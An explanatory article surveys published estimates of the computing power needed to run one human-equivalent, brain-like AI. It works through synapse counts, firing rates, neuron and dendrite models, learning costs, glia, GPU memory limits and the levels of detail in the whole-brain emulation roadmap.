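# How much computing power it takes to run one human-equivalent, brain-like AI

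## What it means to run one human-equivalent AI

Runtime compute is the computing power a finished AI system needs to operate, as distinct from the power used to train it. Researchers have tried to estimate it for a brain-like AI that thinks as well as a person does. Such a system would use the learning and reasoning principles of the human brain, and nobody has built one yet. Most estimates start with the brain because it is the only working example. Researchers count what the brain does in a second, convert the count into floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and ask what machine could keep up. One operation is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The estimates differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

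The amount of computing power needed affects whether anyone could keep track of such systems. A government can find and inspect data centres full of specialised chips, but Byrnes (2023) points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that regulation and monitoring look much less plausible if a human-level AI can run on one gaming PC.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It collects input through branching extensions called dendrites and sends output down a long fibre called the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels along the axon. At the far ends of the axon, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that drift across a tiny gap, bind to the next cell and slightly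 raise or lower its voltage. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, the unit counted in most estimates of the brain's computation.

Modellers usually summarise the size of the nudge in a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes over time with the two cells' activity. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists mechanisms that this sketch omits: chemicals that diffuse widely through the tissue, direct electrical junctions between cells, and glia, which are non-neuronal cells that may do more than maintenance. Experts disagree about how much of this a computer would have to reproduce. Some start from simple models and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the full biology and want proof that each simplification is harmless.

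The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, place about 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. The total comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, found 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), whose group ran the later study, still defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. This uncertainty hardly matters for a hardware estimate, since the highest of these figures is only 1.6 times the lowest.

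The number of synapses matters more, because most estimates multiply by it. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and 164 trillion, plus or minus 17%, for the neocortex (nearly all of the cerebral cortex). The calculation often starts from 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, which is at the bottom of the whole-brain range and below the count for the neocortex alone. Using the top of the range instead would multiply the final answer by ten. Baseline firing rates in human recordings are often 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, though some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

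The brain uses very little energy for all this activity. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts its consumption at about 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 watts, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25 watts.

### Three meanings of "human-equivalent"

Estimates of the computing power needed to run a human-equivalent AI differ partly because researchers have different machines in mind.

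One possible target is a copy of a particular person's brain. Following a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a program that reproduces the brain's internal chain of cause and effect at some chosen level of detail. They call a program that only has to match the brain's outputs a simulation. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs, and the amount of hardware required depends heavily on that.

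Carlsmith instead looks for a number of FLOP/s that would suffice to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, where a task is a specified relation between inputs and outputs. His examples are writing code to solve a complex problem within an hour, reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week, and earning a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. The deadlines are part of the tasks, so the definition requires human speed. It doesn't cover consciousness or personal identity, and it doesn't require a single system to equal the best human at everything simultaneously. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough under this definition.

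Byrnes considers an AI that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. This is intellectually harder than matching an ordinary brain, but it may well need less hardware, because Byrnes lets engineers redesign the algorithm for silicon, leave out functions that science does not need (such as the sense of smell), and spend about three years improving its efficiency. Under those conditions, he gives 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough to run it.

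So a large estimate for an emulation and a small one for a redesigned scientist need not contradict each other. Some authors use the brain only as a unit of measure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a study of the computing capacity of civilisations, sets one "brain-equivalent" at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s but states that this much computing would not necessarily reproduce a human mind.

For a hardware estimate, the natural unit to count as one AI is one continuing stream of thought, whether or not it shares its chips with others. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) observes that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and he would count each friend separately.

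### Enough hardware, and what it leaves open

An estimate based on the brain shows how much computing power would be enough, but not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge with only one existing bridge to study. Counting its bricks might establish that 100,000 are enough, but it wouldn't show how many fewer a better design could use.

The saving could be large or small. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that on at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If so, no machine could match the full range of human abilities with much less computing power. Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound and guesses that cutting irrelevant functions would reduce it by a factor of two or so. He is less sure how well silicon suits the brain's algorithm compared with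 neurons.

A hardware estimate also doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right software. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But Carlsmith wrote in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of contexts. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues cited models that reproduce specific behaviours, though these still fall well short of a whole worm. They estimate that a simulation of the worm's nervous system would fit comfortably on a single modern graphics card, but researchers lack data on how its neurons behave, which a faster computer would not supply.

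Training takes compute beyond what is needed to run the system. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture, while training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. (FLOP counts total operations, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them.) The gap may be much narrower for a brain-like system. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of that engineer's work. He contrasts this with the ratio of "several hundred million" that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had suggested for AI, and admits that he has no great explanation for the difference.

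People also learn while they work, and runtime estimates vary in how much of that learning they include. The two scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues use for their hardware estimates omit long-term changes in the synapses, so the emulation could not form new memories. A runtime estimate for a working scientist has to include the computation needed to learn on the job.

### What the hardware has to supply

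Most AI runs on GPUs, graphics processors that come either as consumer cards or as larger accelerators for data centres. Manufacturers advertise a peak FLOP/s for each card, but this figure means little unless the numerical precision is also given, meaning how many bits the card uses for each number. A 32-bit number occupies four bytes and a 16-bit number two. Cards generally process shorter numbers faster, so the same card can have several peak ratings. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic when they estimate operations and 32-bit storage when they estimate memory. FLOP/s measure the machine that would stand in for the brain, so using them doesn't presuppose that neurons do arithmetic.

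Memory capacity is the number of bytes a card can hold ready for use, and a brain simulation can exceed it long before it exceeds the card's processing speed. In the simplified models of Zanichelli and colleagues, a mouse brain needs around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single Blackwell Ultra, a data-centre card, can supply. But it also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and that card holds 288 gigabytes, so memory alone raises the count to between four and seven cards. Programmers can sometimes reduce the memory needed by doing more computation. Carlsmith reports that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of his brain simulation, he had the program regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

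Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a card can read from its memory. The Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090, the card in Byrnes's gaming PC, can perform about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s but read only about 10¹² bytes per second. If a program needed a new four-byte number from memory for every operation, the card could deliver only 2.5 × 10¹¹ numbers per second, and its arithmetic units would spend more than 99% of their time waiting. Real programs avoid this by reusing each number many times after fetching it. How much reuse a brain-like algorithm would allow is an open question, and much of the memory problem depends on the answer.

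A power estimate that counts only arithmetic could be far too low, because moving data also takes energy. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times the energy of adding them. *Neuromorphic engineering* gives a lower ratio, about a thousand to one for loading a single byte from off-chip memory.

Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a real program achieves. Waiting for memory, slow links between cards and inefficient code all lower it. At 30% utilisation, an AI that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would require cards with a combined peak of about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith sets these losses aside and assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate. He warns that his figures don't directly show which actual computers would suffice.

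The route from the brain to a number of cards begins with a multiplication:

FLOP/s needed = synaptic events per second × operations per event × k

Here k is the speed-up factor, the number of seconds of human thought that the AI completes in one second of real time, so that k = 1 is human speed. The operations per event depend on how much of the biology the program has to reproduce. Two further quantities come from the design of the AI: the bytes it must hold, and the bytes it must move for each second of thought. Each gives its own minimum number of cards:

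- for arithmetic, the FLOP/s needed ÷ (peak FLOP/s per card × utilisation)
- for storage, the bytes held ÷ the memory capacity per card
- for data traffic, the bytes moved per second of thought × k ÷ the memory bandwidth per card

The number of cards needed is the largest of the three, rounded up, provided the work divides evenly among the cards and the links between them are fast enough. That condition matters a lot for anything the size of a mammal's brain, because Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks at that scale, ahead of raw processing power. Multiplying the number of cards by the watts each one draws gives the total power, which can be compared with the brain's 20 watts. A higher k raises the arithmetic and the traffic in proportion but doesn't change the storage requirement.

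## Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith calls his way of counting synaptic events the mechanistic method, because it starts from the brain's biological mechanisms. His other three methods start from the abilities of particular brain regions, the physical limits on energy use, and the brain's communication capacity. He puts the most weight on the mechanistic method.

The method depends on a claim about what a program can leave out. A neuron contains a great deal of chemistry, but Carlsmith argues that whatever happens inside it can matter to thinking only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A program that takes in the same signals and sends out the same signals would do the neuron's job, even if it skipped most of the chemistry. A set of such programs, one for every cell involved in thinking, should then be able to do what the brain does. The total cost has four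 parts:

FLOP/s needed = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signals

Synaptic transmission is the effect of an arriving spike on the receiving cell. A "firing decision" is the step from all those effects to a spike or no spike. Carlsmith calculates the first part by multiplying three numbers:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per event = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

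The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of ten, and the computation per event contributes a factor of a hundred.

### How many events happen in a second

Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, assuming roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Synapses are hard to count more accurately because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, are visible only under an electron microscope, and start to decay shortly after death. Zanichelli and colleagues' count for the neocortex, 1.64 × 10¹⁴, is in the lower part of Carlsmith's range, but it excludes the cerebellum, so it isn't a total for the whole brain.

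Carlsmith departs furthest from earlier estimates on the firing rate, which many of them assumed was around 100 spikes per second. In 1999, for example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use averages of 1 to 10. Neurons can fire much faster, and some human cortical cells exceed 300 spikes per second in slices of tissue.

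Carlsmith uses a still lower firing rate because spikes use energy: after each one, the cell has to pump charged atoms back across its membrane. In a 2003 paper that Carlsmith relies on, Lennie compared the energy each spike uses with the energy available to the cortex and concluded that its neurons average only 0.16 spikes per second. Under assumptions that all tend to understate the energy each spike uses, the average rose to 0.94. He calculated that a sustained average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body does.

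Recordings may also overstate the average firing rate, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that researchers could easily miss them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, combined several kinds of evidence and suggested an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith narrows the range to between 0.1 and 1.

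The human recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues cite suggest higher rates, with baselines of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second. If those were averages for the whole brain, there would be four or five times as many synaptic events as Carlsmith estimates. But on Lennie's figures, 4 spikes per second is more than twice the rate that would use up the brain's entire energy supply. Either the recordings over-represent active cells or Lennie overestimated the energy each spike uses. Carlsmith allows for the second possibility. He thinks an average of 10 spikes per second is conceivable, which would raise the top of his range tenfold.

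### What one event has to compute

The simplest estimate counts one operation for each spike that arrives at a synapse, because the program only has to add the synaptic weight to a running total for the receiving cell. Artificial neural networks usually multiply each input by its weight first, which makes two operations. However, their inputs resemble firing rates, and a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. A single spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program can add the weight without multiplying.

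The addition doesn't need to be very precise. In most of the estimates Carlsmith collected, the strength of one synapse holds about one to five bits of information, and one source gives six or seven bits for the cell's voltage. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate, while Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic.

A spike arriving at a real synapse only sometimes triggers the release of a chemical signal. The probability is below 10% at some release sites and above 90% at others. A program can imitate this randomness with little computation by drawing random numbers from a simple distribution, but most network models leave it out. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complex ways.

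Modelling the timing of the cell's response could take more operations. The channels in the receiving cell open and close over many milliseconds, and how the voltage changes over that time affects how spikes that arrive close together add up. In 2010, Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations per spike for a response lasting 20 milliseconds. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could summarise this response simply or leave it out. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 operations per event covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for anything he has missed.

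Both ends of the range assume that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, that would mean 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, at least a thousand times the number of synaptic events. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem rather than something the brain's abilities depend on. Ordinary neural-network software similarly wastes a lot of time multiplying by zero, which some chip designers try to avoid. A large cortical simulation from 2009 already updated its neurons at regular time steps but its synapses only when a spike arrived.

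### Charging every neuron at its maximum rate

In the preprint *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) reach a much higher figure, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, from nearly the same quantities. They treat each spike as the result of a neuron adding up its inputs. Adding up a thousand numbers takes 999 additions, so a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses performs about 10³ to 10⁴ operations per spike. That is roughly one operation per synaptic input, the same as Carlsmith's lower figure.

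They then multiply by 86 billion neurons and by the fastest rate at which a neuron could possibly fire. After each spike there is a refractory period of 0.5 to 1 millisecond during which the neuron cannot fire again, which sets a ceiling of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. The choice of firing rate explains the whole gap between the two estimates:

| Spikes per second | Operations per spike | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
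|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Ma and Guo, low) | 10³ | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2,000 (Ma and Guo, high) | 10⁴ | 1.72 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.1 (Carlsmith's low rate) | 10³ | 8.6 × 10¹² |
| 1 (Carlsmith's high rate) | 10⁴ | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |

The last two rows match the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith gets at one operation per event.

A brain could not run at the maximum rate of 1,000 spikes per second. On Lennie's figures, 13 spikes per second would already take more energy than the body has, and the maximum is more than 75 times that rate. The fastest of the small networks that Ma and Guo describe, a group of ten neurons with every possible connection, fired at about 340 spikes per second. They present their figures as a maximum, which may be a reasonable limit on what the cells could do. But hardware built to meet it would have capacity for thousands of spikes for every one that occurs.

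The even larger number in their abstract, 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, comes from a different calculation that converts the brain's storage capacity into operations. The storage figure assumes neurons can distinguish moments as short as the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Ma and Guo's own rough guess at the timing precision of real neurons is at least 25 orders of magnitude coarser. Neither calculation is a good reason to raise Carlsmith's range.

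### The decision to fire

Working out when each neuron fires may take about as much computing power as handling the spikes that arrive at synapses, even though the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. The synapse budget covers only the moments when a spike arrives, whereas a program may have to check every neuron at every time step. With a thousand steps per second and at most one spike per second, those checks can make up for the smaller number of neurons. Barak Pearlmutter, another of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, instead considered the computation for neurons negligible because synapses are so much more numerous.

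The cost then depends on how complicated each check is. Carlsmith scales several models of a single neuron up to 10¹¹ neurons:

| Model of one neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold function from artificial neural networks | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | 13 per millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 1,200 per millisecond | about 10¹⁷ |
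| Deep network imitating a detailed cortical neuron | about 2 × 10⁷ per millisecond | about 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed cortical neuron itself (very rough) | about 10¹⁰ per millisecond | about 10²⁴ |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from the 1950s, uses equations to track the flow of charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. Izhikevich reduced such models to two equations and argues that his version still produces the firing patterns seen in real neurons. Carlsmith treats Izhikevich's model as a sensible default. He thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model includes more detail than a program would need and uses it for his upper figure, so his range for firing decisions is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

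Part of his evidence is that simple models often predict spikes well. In a 2005 test by Brette and Gerstner, a simplified model predicted 96% of a more detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds. In tests on real cells in a dish, simplified models have predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, a common type of cortical neuron. These results are weaker than they sound, because many of the experiments inject current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, and a cell in a dish may behave differently from one in a working brain.

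It is also unclear how accurate a model has to be, because in most of the brain nobody knows what a given neuron does. Carlsmith compares this to predicting human speech. A model might correctly predict the volume, the common sounds and when speakers take turns, without producing a meaningful sentence.

Researchers do understand what a few circuits are for. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and related animals generate the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles, and models at the Hodgkin-Huxley level reproduce those rhythms. Simulations with very different synapse strengths can produce nearly the same rhythm, which suggests that a program needn't copy every synapse's strength exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models fail to capture its smooth transitions between modes of operation. The circuits that researchers have modelled successfully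 may also be unusually easy to model.

Artificial neural networks provide less direct support. Their units only add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function, yet the networks can perform very complex tasks, and engineers can often swap one such function for another. This suggests that exactly how a neuron produces a spike might matter less than the fact that its response is nonlinear (not proportional to its input). Biological neurons could still be doing something quite different.

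The time step affects the estimate about as much as the choice of neuron model. Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then calculate all its spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar appears to count the Hodgkin-Huxley model's 1,200 operations only when a neuron fires. At one spike per second, that would lower the whole-brain figure from about 10¹⁷ to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But some simulated networks behave correctly only with steps of a thousandth of a millisecond, and a model that normally uses one-millisecond steps would need a thousand times as much computation to run at that step size.

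### Computation in the dendrites

Many of these models treat a neuron as a single point where all inputs meet. In real neurons, inputs arrive along branching dendrites, where the combined effect of nearby inputs can be larger or smaller than their sum. Dendrites can also produce spikes of their own. In one set of measurements in living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computing power firing decisions require.

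Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the foundation that published Carlsmith's report, argued that dendrites can add only a limited amount of computation. In many models, each section of dendrite adds up some of the neuron's inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the number of sections can't exceed the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes one operation and a nonlinear function takes ten. A point neuron then needs 1,010 operations. Dividing the inputs among ten sections of dendrite raises this to 1,120, an increase of 11%. Even with one section for every input, the total would be about 11 times that of a point neuron.

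This limit assumes that the program already performs operations for every input at every time step, but Carlsmith's synapse estimate counts them only when a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each carrying one spike per second, receives an average of one spike per millisecond, which might take a single operation. If a hundred sections of dendrite each needed even one operation every millisecond, the neuron would need about a hundred times as many operations. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem but notes that actual models tend to use fewer sections, and that a program might not have to update them at every step.

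Researchers have also measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network has to be to imitate it. In a 2003 study by Poirazi and colleagues, a small two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, compared with 82% for a single layer. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of another simulated pyramidal cell with more than 90% accuracy using a single nonlinear function for all its dendrites. Both results suggest that dendrites add little to the computing power needed.

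In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained deep networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex would respond to random inputs. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. The difficulty came mainly from NMDA receptors, which make the effect of an input depend on the local voltage. After they removed this dependence from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

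The larger network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of the neuron's activity. Each step counts as two operations, so one neuron needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

A brain-like AI may not need this much computing power, for several reasons. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper limit, since a smaller one might do the same job. They also required it to match the neuron's voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and thinking may not depend on that much precision. Finally, needing a large network to predict something doesn't mean that the thing has the network's abilities. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does.

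On the other hand, the network imitated a simulated neuron, and a real one might be harder to predict. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits, which would be a much more convincing test. Christiano was very sceptical that this would work. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence that simple models miss much of what a neuron can do. For now, he treats the network's result as suggesting hidden complexity, but not as strong evidence by itself.

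### Learning

So far, the synaptic weights have stayed fixed. An AI that learns as it works also has to change them, which takes extra operations.

Some changes in the brain are too rare to matter to the estimate. An adult human brain appears to grow at most hundreds of new neurons per day. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Even if each such change took an enormous number of operations, together they would add little to the computing power needed for 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. Changes in synaptic strength are much more frequent. Some last for less than a second, and some depend on timing differences of a few milliseconds between spikes.

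Nobody knows which rule the brain uses to make these changes, so Carlsmith looks at what various proposed rules would cost:

- Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it joins, need perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update.
- Gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, roughly doubles the cost of running the network.
- A model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't erase old ones. It might multiply the cost by anything from 2 to 30.
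- Second-order methods, which use more mathematical information for each adjustment, would cost far more, but Carlsmith had not heard anyone argue that the brain uses them.

The brain's energy use is another rough guide to how much computation learning adds. Lennie attributed more than half of the neocortex's energy to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the estimate for signalling alone. Carlsmith doesn't give this argument much weight, because a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

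He settles on 1 to 100 operations per synaptic event for learning, the same as for transmission. Several experts found this reasonable, but the neuroscientist Konrad Kording did not, and suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses. The estimate would also rise if a program had to update every synapse's learning variables each millisecond instead of waiting for a spike. At one operation per update, this would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

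Transmission, firing decisions and learning each have a budget of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Adding them gives three times that amount, but Carlsmith rounds to the nearest power of ten, so the total is still 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Slower chemical signals and glia

Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and change how whole groups of cells behave. These signals clearly matter to thinking and behaviour, but Carlsmith's best guess is that simulating them would not add much to the computing power already needed for spikes and learning.

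Signalling chemicals such as neuropeptides probably add little to the computing power needed, mainly because they act slowly and are released infrequently. Neuropeptides are large molecules whose effects can last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. It can take several hundred spikes to release a single packet of them, and cells that produce the hormone oxytocin release about one packet every few seconds. If every neuron in the brain did the same, there would be around 3 × 10¹⁰ releases per second, hundreds of times fewer than the lowest estimate of synaptic events. Many of these signals also reach many cells at once, so a program wouldn't have to calculate a separate message for each pair of neurons.

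Glia are harder to dismiss. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes track evidence that the fish's actions aren't working, then trigger a change in behaviour. Astrocytes can detect activity at a single synapse, and some respond within about 120 milliseconds, though many other responses take seconds. The number of glia limits how much computation they are likely to add. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, rather than ten times as many, as scientists once thought, and astrocytes make up perhaps 20% to 40% of them. For 10¹¹ glia to add 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each would need 10,000 operations per second, nearly as many as it takes to simulate a neuron with the Izhikevich model. That is possible, but Carlsmith found no evidence that requires it.

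In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma argues that estimates usually range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s because researchers count different events. He says that including dendrites, and then slow chemical signals and glia, raises the figure by orders of magnitude, but he offers no new measurements. In Carlsmith's calculation, however, most of the spread comes from uncertainty about ordinary spikes and synapses, before glia are included.

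### Why Carlsmith leans towards lower numbers

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's (2020) summary of his findings, gives reasons the answer could fall outside his range. Reasons for a higher number include finer time steps, dendrites and learning that require more computation, and higher synapse counts or firing rates. Another is a general expectation that biology is too complex, or too efficient, for digital hardware to copy with little computation.

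The computing power needed may be lower than this count suggests, because a program may not have to reproduce all of the brain's activity. Neurons are noisy, and many of them carry overlapping information. Large groups often vary together in a few simple patterns, so modelling each cell separately may be unnecessary. Evolution was also limited to slow, unreliable parts, restricted space and energy, and changes to existing designs. An engineer without those limits might find a way to do the same work with less computation. Finally, counting the components of a human-made computer in a similar way could overstate how many FLOP/s it performs, so the method may overstate the brain's figure too.

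Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more compelling than those for higher ones. He admits that this is partly because it is easier to show that an amount of computing is enough, which takes one working program, than to show that it is necessary, which requires ruling out every program that uses less. Many of the arguments for higher numbers also rest on ignorance, and he points out that being unable to rule out a number doesn't make it the best guess. The arguments for lower numbers are hard to turn into a figure, though Byrnes later tried by asking what an engineer could leave out.

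Taking all four methods together, Carlsmith thinks it "more likely than not" that a computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could match the brain's performance if someone wrote suitable software. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required below 10%. The estimate from the deep network that imitates a cortical neuron is twice that, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. These probabilities express his personal confidence and don't come from a statistical calculation.

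They also depend heavily on whom he asked. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts but did not rigorously try to find a representative sample. Some joined because another expert recommended them, and all had to be willing to discuss the question. He thinks this probably favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. Several experts also told him that opinions in the field, sometimes including their own, are shaped partly by gut feeling, the tradition a scientist trained in, or the hope that one's own research will turn out to be important.

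## Simulating brain tissue at different levels of detail

In calculating his range, Carlsmith assumed that a program can leave out most of a neuron's chemistry. Researchers who want to copy brain tissue faithfully can't assume this, because nobody knows how much detail they can safely omit. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, therefore estimates the hardware needed at several levels of detail. Its figures for running one human brain in real time range from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

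### The levels of emulation

The roadmap has eleven levels. The first two treat the brain as a set of functional modules or a map of connected regions, and the last tracks quantum interactions. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no FLOP/s for those three. Among the other eight, each level from the fourth onwards adds smaller objects to what the level before it tracked:

| Level | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
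|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, their spikes, changing synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, ion channels and charged atoms in each part of a cell | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of about 100 small molecules in each part | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
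| 8. Protein complexes | How the proteins are assembled | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they sit | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10. Single molecules | Position and velocity of 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

A population model works much like an artificial neural network. A level 4 model simulates individual cells, treating each as a single point that collects inputs and fires. A level 5 model divides each neuron into compartments short enough to have a roughly uniform voltage, and solves equations such as Hodgkin and Huxley's for each one. Level 6 adds the chemistry inside the compartments, including the neurotransmitters that carry signals across synapses.

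Stopping at any of these levels works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that the finer details can be ignored without changing how the system behaves at that level. An emulator of a computer chip can ignore the constant fluctuations in the chip's electric currents and track only ones and zeros. A simulation of turbulent water can't ignore the small swirls, because they keep changing the large ones. If the brain has scale separation at level 4, a programmer can leave out level 5 and everything more detailed. If there is no scale separation at any level, no emulation will behave like the original. The roadmap cites one experiment that should make people cautious about the less detailed levels, in which stimulating a single neuron influenced a sensory decision.

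Simulating the brain at a higher level takes less computing power but requires more understanding of how the brain works. To simulate molecules, a programmer mainly needs basic mechanics and an enormous list of positions. To replace a brain region with a module, the programmer has to know what the region computes. An AI designed on the brain's principles would belong near the top of the table. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to need more detail than later ones, because researchers would not yet know what they could leave out.

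In an informal poll, the workshop's participants mostly favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about higher-level models, and two thought a first emulation might need elements of levels 8 or 9. Fiala, whose list of levels the roadmap adapted, thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain. But he thought capturing everything that ion channels, chemical messengers and random synapses contribute would probably require level 6 or lower.

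The roadmap thanks only 13 participants by name, yet the computing power needed for the levels of detail they favoured varies by a factor of ten million. They were also answering a harder question than the one an AI builder faces. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between an emulation that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, which is all a human-equivalent AI has to do, and one that behaves like a particular person and keeps most of that person's memories.

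### How the large numbers arise

Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of objects to update by the operations per update and the updates per second. For electrophysiology:

10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ steps per second = 10²² FLOP/s

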